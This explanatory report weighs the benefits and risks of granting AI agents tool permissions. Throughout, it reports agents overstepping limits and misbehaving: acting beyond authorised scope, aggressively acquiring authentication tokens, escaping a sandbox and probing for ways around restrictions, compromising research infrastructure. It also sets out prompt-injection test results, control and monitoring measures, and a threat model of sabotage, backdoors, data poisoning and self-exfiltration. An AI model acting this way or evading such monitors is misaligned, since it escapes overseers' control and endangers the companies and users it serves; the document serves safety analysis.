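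The tasks and the participants were too different for a direct comparison with Anthropic's testers. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, and there were only 18 of them. The result suggests that people do much better when they understand the prompts and see fewer of them.

In a second group, a model handled some actions itself and referred the others to the person. It referred all seven of the overreaching actions, but people blocked them only 53.9% of the time.

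Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

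Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the difference could come from how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose ten sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 160 manual sessions in total and 400 in auto mode, the shares are about 6% and 2.5%, although the number of harmful sessions is the same. Anthropic doesn't report the totals that would rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

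Anthropic meant to compare auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, not with careful human review. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action with care, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. There is reasonably good evidence that a reviewing model does better than inattentive human approval, which is probably the usual kind, but that evidence is no reason to stop a careful engineer from checking changes to a hospital's database.

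### What outside tests found

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The Codex results are more informative about reviewing models, because 19.03% of attempts succeeded without restrictions and Auto-review seems to have prevented about two thirds of those. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since that test.

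Apollo Research spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting artificial failures into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the cases the reviewer had missed with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the reviewer on cases that Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all cases, shared and unshared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

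The gain on the unshared cases is good evidence of a real improvement, since Anthropic could not have adjusted the reviewer to fit them. The cases were more malicious than what Claude does unprompted, so the 7% figure isn't an estimate for everyday use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) focuses on the design questions the work raised, including what it means for a user to authorise an action when the agent works alone for days.

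Vague requests are a much harder test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as to cancel jobs or delete old files, that left the exact target or limits unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went out of scope. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the others. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks.

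Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions that reached it, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The Claude Code figure covers only 24 actions, and the reviewer was inconsistent, approving 13 of them the first time, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted them twice.

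The reviewers' mistakes are understandable, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that nobody had stated. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose, and the benchmark counted only the user's own files as in scope. No reviewer could have worked that out from the request. But the person who wrote it would have known, and these tests don't measure that advantage of human approval.

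The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
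| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas making a reviewer more or less cautious usually reduces one and increases the other. Using a more capable OpenAI model did not have this effect. Codex's reviewer then approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77. This conflicts with OpenAI's finding that more powerful models are better at judging risk and intent, perhaps because a more capable model still can't apply a rule it hasn't been given.

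Some errors remained after the rules were clear. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, mostly because they seemed minor or reversible. Hiding the tools' output from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, also led to more misses once the scope was stated. When Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same test, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and letting the reviewers read the output as well cut them to 2%. Reading the output did not help when the scope was unstated. The reviewers saw no injected text in these tests, so the results don't measure the protection that hiding the output provides.

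A model that reads only the command, like a person who reads only the prompt, may not be able to tell what the command will do, since the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox, then shows a reviewing model what happened. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the earlier state.

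In 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool hid a harmful action, the harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. One of the six systems was Anthropic's auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the comparison tests Anthropic's design rather than its product. Caper can't take back an email or a payment, so it keeps outside network access off.

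### Asking people fewer and larger questions

Models are best suited to reviewing the hundreds of small exceptions that people approve without careful checking. People know more than a model does about what they want, so they should focus on questions about their preferences.

An AI system can ask a person to approve its plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products in use show people a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits get more informative displays. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of how the agent carries it out. For example, the plan may correctly include deleting an old test database, but the agent may later type the name of the wrong database.

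Showing people every detail doesn't solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 employees of a large technology company using an agent that lets people edit its plan and asks them before irreversible actions. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In a later study, people using a redesigned display found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they felt more confident when they missed one. These studies were small and looked at wrong answers rather than dangerous commands, but they make it doubtful that a better display alone would be enough.

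The timing of the check matters too. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at intermediate points with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

The most obvious place for an approval prompt is before a step that nobody can undo. People already seem to take more care with these steps, since 76.6% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Developers can also reduce the number of such steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins. For reversible work, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests letting the agent finish a logical unit and then showing the person all the changes together.

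Asking for approval less often is dangerous if the system asks about the wrong actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates an agent that handles payments for a user who grows more careless with each prompt. Under a policy that asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that never triggered a question. The exact figures depend on assumptions about user fatigue. The simulations also show that a limit on each payment is not enough without a limit on the total.

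People who get fewer prompts also don't necessarily answer them more carefully. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided everything. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that whatever still reaches them is acceptable, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

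A person can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, without approval prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works only if the person is watching and the harmful step is slow enough to stop.

The most promising question may be what the agent is allowed to touch, asked before any work starts. Agents rarely ask it themselves. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched off approval prompts and gave several coding agents 2,208 versions of routine requests, most of them missing some detail. In the runs where the agents acted, they hit a wrong target or went further than necessary between 55.8% and 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Hints that a mistake would affect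 a shared or live system barely made them more hesitant.

When Yang and colleagues added their sentence about scope and restarted the three agents, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of its tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. The researchers had taken each sentence from the benchmark's answers, so it contained exactly the right rule. A real user would have to think of the rule, or the agent would have to ask for it, and the experiment did not measure how many questions the agent would need to ask.

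## How can a developer weigh the gain against the risk?

A developer can withhold a tool, grant it with limits, require approval to use it, or grant it freely. One agent may get a mixture of these. For example, a coding agent might edit one folder freely, need approval to contact an unfamiliar website, and have no key to the production system. Developers therefore usually decide on individual permissions rather than on a whole agent.

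### Apollo's questions, applied to an email assistant

In their checklist for such decisions, Stix and colleagues ask whether the system needs the affordance for its task, what else the affordance would make possible, how little permission would be enough, and whether the benefit is worth the loss of human oversight.

One example is an assistant that summarises and answers a user's email. The proposal is to give it access to the user's email account, calendar and files, and to the internet, with permission to read, send and delete messages and download attachments.

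Two of these are unnecessary. The assistant can answer email without the internet, because the user can supply any information it lacks. It also doesn't need to delete messages, since archiving them clears the inbox just as well and lets the user get them back. The rest of the access is useful, but each part allows more than the task requires.

| Access | What could go wrong | A smaller grant |
|---|---|---|
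| The user's files | The assistant attaches a confidential file to a message | One folder that only the user can add to |
| All received email | It reveals one person's messages to another | The current email thread only |
| The calendar | It mentions a private appointment | A view that shows only free and busy times |
| Attachments | It downloads malware | No downloads, or only small files of safer types |

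The smaller grants have a price. An assistant that can read only the current thread won't find what the user agreed to last month.

Requiring the user to approve each message can also protect the files, because the user can check the attachments. Without approval, the assistant could send hundreds of messages that nobody has read. The user has the least oversight when a system may run any code, because it can then act without the user knowing.

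Stix and colleagues also ask whether the assistant should be able to request more access. This would make it more useful, but users may approve requests without thinking. The developer should repeat the assessment when the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one.

The example deliberately leaves out attacks by email, but in practice they matter a great deal because anyone who knows the address can send the assistant a prompt injection. This risk strengthens the case for the narrow folder and for approval before sending.

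### A rule for comparing the options

The checklist doesn't settle how much benefit justifies how much risk. A simple rule is to grant access when the expected value of the added work exceeds the expected harm plus the cost of safeguards:

V > H + C

V is the value of what the agent achieves with the access, beyond what would happen without it. If a programmer could do the same step in five minutes, V is only the value of those five minutes.

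A developer can calculate the expected harm, H, by multiplying the probability of each thing that might go wrong by the loss it would cause, then adding up the results.

C is the cost of building and running the safeguards, including reviewers' time and the work lost when a safeguard blocks something harmless. This cost can settle the decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that for high-consequence tasks, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that a human worker is cheaper than an AI agent.

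Withholding the tool gives a net value of zero. If several options have a positive net value, the developer should pick the one with the highest V − H − C.

Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, and 2 of them are dangerous. If the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands apply, people catch 13.6% of dangerous actions and the reviewing model catches 89%. On average, people would then miss 2 × 0.864, or about 1.73, dangerous actions a month, and the reviewing model would miss 2 × 0.11, or 0.22.

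Let L be the loss from each missed action. Before running costs, the tool is worth V − 0.22L with automatic review, so withholding it is better once L exceeds about 4.5V. With human review, that threshold falls to about 0.58V, barely above the 0.5V that applies with no review.

Suppose the month's work is worth $20,000 and each missed dangerous action costs $100,000. Suppose also that limiting the agent to a disposable copy of the database would lose a fifth of the benefit but reduce the loss from each such action to $2,000.

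| Option | Value of the work | Expected harm | Net value before safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Grant freely | $20,000 | $200,000 | −$180,000 |
| Human approval | $20,000 | $172,800 | −$152,800 |
| Reviewing model | $20,000 | $22,000 | −$2,000 |
| Disposable copy, no review | $16,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Disposable copy and reviewing model | $16,000 | $440 | $15,560 |

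The copy does well because it reduces the loss from every dangerous action, including those a reviewer would miss. The figures are invented, though, and the result would reverse if the copy made the agent nearly useless.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to estimate what extra checks are worth. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped only 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the reviewing model would have allowed. In the hypothetical case without the copy, adding human approval to automatic review would therefore prevent about 0.011 dangerous actions a month, which is worth about $1,140, or 11 cents for each of 10,000 prompts. That would rarely pay for a careful reading of each prompt. Paying a careful person to review only the 20 riskiest actions could be well worth the money.

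### Where the rule breaks down

The result depends heavily on the rate of dangerous actions, which developers rarely know. If there were 20 dangerous actions a month instead of 2, withholding would beat automatic review once L exceeded 0.45V, rather than 4.5V. Even after 10,000 actions with no dangerous ones, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which is worse than the hypothetical case assumed. This estimate also holds only if future actions resemble past ones, and a new model or tool can make them differ.

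The catch rate is also uncertain. Based on Anthropic's small set of real cases, the reviewing model could plausibly miss between 9% and 30% of dangerous actions. Withholding would become better at 5.6V with a 9% miss rate, but at only 1.7V with a 30% miss rate.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models how a developer can decide while uncertain about how accurate the agent is, how closely its objectives match the developer's, and which problems it can reach and solve. When the agent's values differ from the developer's, the developer should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if alignment is nearly perfect. Handing a particular decision to an imperfectly aligned agent can still be worthwhile if its greater ability to reach and solve problems adds enough value. This is a good argument for judging each permission separately, though it doesn't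 supply the probabilities that developers lack.

Expected cost also doesn't show whether a company could survive the loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $1,000, the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A company worth $100 million could survive losing $1,000 every month, but a single $1 billion loss would bankrupt it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore sets a stricter rule for harm that is both irreversible and greater than an institution can tolerate. The institution has to withhold the permission or send the action through a separate process that no agent runs, because detecting the harm afterwards would be too late to undo it.

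Stix and colleagues likewise reject giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. But such prohibitions need some standard for how plausible a path to disaster must be. Almost any internet access could contribute to a disaster through a long enough chain of events, and a developer who banned all such access would have no agents left.

Copies of a model can also fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying a database on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails on a typical day. If one flaw causes them all, nothing happens on most days, and then all 1,000 copies fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but a team that can repair one database a day can't repair 1,000. This worry is realistic, since Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real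 company in all four of its test runs.

Safeguards can also miss the same things. In the experiment with planted commands, people caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewing model also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the errors are independent, so it would make the combination look safer than it was. One of the criteria for automating an action in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) is that, if a trained model does the checking, the developer should measure how independent it is of the model that acts.

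Part of the loss may also fall on outsiders. The organisations that AI agents attacked in the summer of 2026 had no say in the tests. Suppose the company in the hypothetical case bears only $20,000 of each $100,000 loss. Automatic review without the copy then earns the company $15,600, while everyone together still loses $2,000. The developer can correct this by counting everyone's losses, but it has little incentive to do so unless someone makes it pay for them.

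A single company may also be unable to count these failures. Reid and colleagues describe failures that arise between the agents of different organisations, outside any single organisation's controls. A developer won't discover those by testing only its own agent.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

A developer who estimates H for each permission separately and adds up the results will miss dangerous combinations, such as reading private files and contacting the network. The harm from granting network access depends on what the agent can already read. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) points out that a user can create this combination by accident, by installing two add-ons that each passed a safety check.

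*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that this can happen between agents too. If two agents each have one of the two capabilities needed to unlock a forbidden third, neither can reach it alone, but together they can. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs can't represent this, because neither capability leads to the forbidden one by itself. Approving components one at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that the system they form is safe.

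Software can limit the data leaks that become possible when an agent combines tools. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each piece of data a record of where it may go. When an agent combines several pieces, the result may go only where every piece was allowed to go. A summary of a confidential document therefore keeps the document's restrictions, and the agent can't escape them by rewriting the text. This works only when the system can observe the data moving, and it relies on accurate descriptions of the tools.

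*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* deals with authority more generally. Its standard, least autonomy, also covers what an agent could lead other agents to do.

The method starts with a map of the company's resources, arranged like an organisation chart, and a list of what each agent may do. One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The method keeps the links that connect distant or sensitive parts of the company. It then credits each agent with its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach through these links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

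- No agent's total reach spans more of the company than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly authorised every link.
- The links create no forbidden combination, such as an agent that can influence whoever approves its requests.

In one worked example, an agent writes market-risk reports and puts evidence in a review queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to release what the first has requested. Each has a reach of about 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5. But the first agent supplies the evidence used to judge its own request, so the pair fails the third condition. A review of each agent's permissions separately could easily have approved both.

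The method finds possible combinations without estimating how likely agents are to use them, so it may raise many false alarms. Its measure of distance also treats reading a resource the same as deleting it, and ignores financial losses and outages. The method can't estimate H, so it's best used to decide which combinations need an estimate.

### Restrict by default, or sort by what can be undone?

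Because H is so uncertain, some people would withhold access until they have evidence that granting it is safe. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that an agent should have less authority when there is less evidence about it, and that it must never set its own limits. For example, a coding agent could propose corrections and tests, but an independent reviewer would check any security-sensitive change before it took effect.

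The best reason for this is that wrongly granting access can do more harm than wrongly refusing it. A developer who refuses access loses some work but can change the decision the next day, while one who grants it could lose the customer database.

A developer who refuses an AI system access to a tool also learns less about how well the system would use it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who gives an AI system only tasks where strong evidence shows that its errors are small. This user delegates less than someone who knew the true error rates, and what they learn depends on what they have already delegated. Tasks that look risky can then remain untested even if the system would do them well. Sandbox trials can supply some of the missing evidence, although an agent may behave differently on real systems.

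A more practical objection to strict protection is that people switch it off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the command line. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts and were bypassing the checks entirely.

Suppose a strict control catches 99% of dangerous actions when it is on, while a more convenient one catches 89% and everybody leaves it on. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across the agents' work, the strict control protects people less overall once they turn it off for more than about 10% of that work.

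This argument has limits. Willison responded to the 89% figure that 11% of the dangerous actions would still get through. An employer can also prevent staff from turning restrictions off, as OpenAI does with its own staff's sandbox settings. And people mostly resist restrictions they notice. A programmer may get tired of 50 prompts a day, but is unlikely to miss a production key that the job never required.

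Others would base the strictness on whether an action can be undone and how far its effects reach. *DelegationBench* (2026) illustrates this with a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable. Deleting it permanently is much riskier. In the rule, reversibility limits L, because the loss from a reversible action is roughly what it takes to notice and undo the mistake.

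*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) scores common actions from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for permanent. Reading or searching scores 0, editing a file with a saved history 0.1, deleting something with a way to restore it 0.7, sending an email 0.8, completing a payment 0.9 and deleting something permanently 1. These are defaults, and a company should change them if its backups or transaction logs make an action easier or harder to undo. The paper gives a separate weight to how far an action's effects can spread, which matters a lot in programming because one edit can affect every system that uses the code.

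Approval doesn't change these scores. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that whether an action can be undone doesn't depend on who authorised it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes from this that, judged by its actions alone, an agent that works entirely alone but can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. This is probably right, given how people treat approval prompts. The same paper allows an exception for agents that read sensitive data. Reading may score 0, but nobody can undo a leak once a later step has sent the data out.

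Small irreversible steps can also add up. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military AI agents, proposes an irreversibility budget. Each action adds its irreversibility score to a running total, and when the total reaches the limit, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue.

Current models do not do this sorting reliably. In DelegationBench, presenting the same decision in equivalent ways changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. A simple keyword rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models tested did. Yet the rule gave different decisions in only nine of 48 pairs of cases that differed in one important feature. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer responds to the right features.

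It seems safer for the developer to sort the known actions into categories in advance and let ordinary code enforce the result. The categories are hard to choose. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. The command line doesn't fit into any single category, so the developer has to sort individual commands.

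In some cases it will still be unclear whether the user has authorised an action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that the required confidence should rise with the severity of the action. The expected-value rule gives a way to set that level. If an authorised action gains G and an unauthorised one loses L, the agent should act only when the probability of authorisation is above L / (L + G). This threshold is 50% when the loss equals the gain, and 99% when the loss is 99 times as large.

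The most destructive actions require confidence so close to certainty that no realistic amount of testing could establish it. For these actions, sorting by reversibility gives the same answer as restriction by default. A developer could let a coding agent edit its project files freely and have it ask before publishing a package, but would never give it a key that can erase both the customer database and the backups.

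## What access do AI companies give the agents that work inside them?

Unlike coding agents at most companies, an AI developer's own agents often need access to the most dangerous systems, because their job is to build AI. They work close to the code that trains their successors, the computing clusters that run it and the software that monitors agents like themselves. They may also be able to reach model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains the weights and has suitable computers can run a copy of the model.

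Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models for its own work, often before releasing them. Access is hardest to limit here because the work can require the permissions a cautious developer would most like to withhold.

### Stronger models, closer to the controls

A company's internal models may be more capable than any it sells. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic has no plans to release it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, so customers will not be able to discover its faults. Models in development may also behave worse than finished ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) notes that they may not yet have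 completed their safety training.

In Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company counted its own internal use among the settings where a model probably has the most power. A later risk report by Anthropic, on Claude Mythos Preview, considers six ways in which a misaligned model could exploit such a position:

1. It could do poor safety research on purpose, a little at a time across many projects.
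2. It could undermine particular safety projects.
3. It could hide backdoors in code for a future misaligned model to use.
4. It could poison the training data of future models.
5. It could copy itself out of the company and operate on its own.
6. It could keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.

Limits on access do much more to stop a model from copying itself than to stop it from sabotaging research. A model that can't read its own weights or contact outside computers will struggle to copy itself out of the company, and a hidden copy inside the company needs computing power that somebody should be able to account for. But an agent that sabotages a safety project may use exactly the same files and clusters as one that does the project well, so someone has to examine the work itself.

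Anthropic has reported cruder behaviour than any of these from its own pilot use. Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens, according to the company's report on that model, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* (2026). This looks more like overeagerness than sabotage, but an agent that collects tokens gains access that nobody decided to give it. Anthropic called the overall risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

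### What the companies gain

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would need to finish them. The results in this table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Human time the task would take | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
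|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so part of the increase could come from choosing more suitable ones. Success also depends on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve their answers.

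Monitoring a training run mostly requires reading logs, while writing serving code means changing the software that loads the weights. In this comparison, the agents did better at monitoring, which seems to need less access. Two kinds of task can't establish a pattern, but a developer may be able to get a good part of the benefit before granting the riskiest permissions.

Agents do more work than people can practically watch. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher reviewing all of that activity at ten times the speed would still need more than four and a half hours a day.

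Researchers still intervene in agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. These interventions slow the work, but they also give people a chance to notice an agent doing something it shouldn't. If agents need less help, people will have fewer such chances.

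In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep three months of access to the best agents. Researchers complained in interviews about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", but a security team that proposes to take agents away can still expect resistance.

Anthropic similarly said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of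 the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that METR's analysis was not a controlled experiment, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

All of these figures concern AI assistance as a whole, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much it would lose by, for example, preventing agents from restarting jobs on a cluster. One of Anthropic's examples suggests a sensible place for a limit. Claude did nearly all of the work on a broken pipeline, diagnosing the problem, repairing it and testing the repair, but asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix, because deployment would affect everyone else.

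### Anthropic's hardening in April 2026

In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and the company's older methods of controlling and monitoring access were no longer adequate for its use of autonomous agents. The team led a company-wide effort to strengthen security. Anthropic prioritised this effort over other work, including research where necessary.

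Anthropic reduced the standing access that staff and automated accounts have to the systems that hold its model weights and customers' data. Standing access is always on, so an attacker who takes over an account, or an agent that finds its password, can use that access at any time. A stolen credential is much less useful if people request access for a particular job and lose it afterwards.

The company also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a program running there can contact an outside computer only if someone has opened a route. This is a useful defence against an agent that tries to send out the weights.

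Anthropic's internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this check, a program that gets into the network may be able to pose as a trusted service. Anthropic also retired some old systems, tightened the sandboxes its workloads run in and made unexpected behaviour on its machines easier to see.

For this work, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's account doesn't list the criteria, so it's hard to judge how demanding they were. But reassigning 150 engineers is better evidence of a company's priorities than a statement of principle, because it delays product work.

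The same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month to rebuild the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that rewarded cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. An extra monitor doesn't help much if people dismiss its warnings, as many users do with approval prompts.

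Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents either in a sandbox or with the reviewing model from auto mode. Software also reviews changes to infrastructure code before they merge. A separate monitoring system reads the records of agents' work afterwards.

After the July incidents, Anthropic extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Both measures imply that the April effort had left gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, says one disclosed case involved unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz's view of the company still improved moderately, because it had revealed problems it could have kept to itself.

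### How OpenAI contains, monitors and stops its agents

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. According to the 日本時事新聞 article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it trains them without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

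For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. That is probably fast enough to interrupt the copying of a large model's weights, but an agent can delete a folder or send out a password in much less time. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program has noticed the problem and given the order.

OpenAI can't isolate its internal agents as completely as a model in training, because an agent that maintains the company's code needs access to it. For these agents, OpenAI relies on alignment tests and close monitoring. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor, built with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that was reviewing the sessions of internal coding agents by March 2026. The monitor examined the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session ended and sent suspicious cases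 to people, so it could help OpenAI prevent a second harmful action but not the first.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that caused problems during internal use that the company's tests had not revealed. It appears to be the model mentioned earlier that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. According to IT Brief New Zealand, previous models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access.

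An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, called it a good sign that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed work inside the company. Mowshowitz agreed that this was good news, but thought it was bad news that such a decision counted as good news. Both reactions seem reasonable, because OpenAI gave up some productivity for safety, but did so after the failures had occurred.

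Some of OpenAI's agents run persistently, like OpenClaw. For these, OpenAI adds agent identities, detailed activity records and trusted control-plane services to its usual sandbox and Auto-review. A control plane is the part of a system that starts programs, sets their permissions and shuts them down.

When an agent uses an employee's account, its records look like the employee's, and nobody can cut it off without locking out the employee too. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems. Using separate control services is consistent with Pirch and colleagues' advice to keep access checks apart from the code that reads incoming text.

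Restrictions on internal agents also have drawbacks, some of which OpenAI has measured. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

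On August 7, OpenAI restricted one model, Astra, to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, the increase made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had previously accounted for about a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by about 2%.

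A company may therefore lose less by restricting one model than it seems, because researchers find other uses for the hardware. The restriction also slows AI development less than one might expect. Whether it makes the company safer depends on whether the models that take over the computing power are less dangerous, and a week of allocation figures can't show that.

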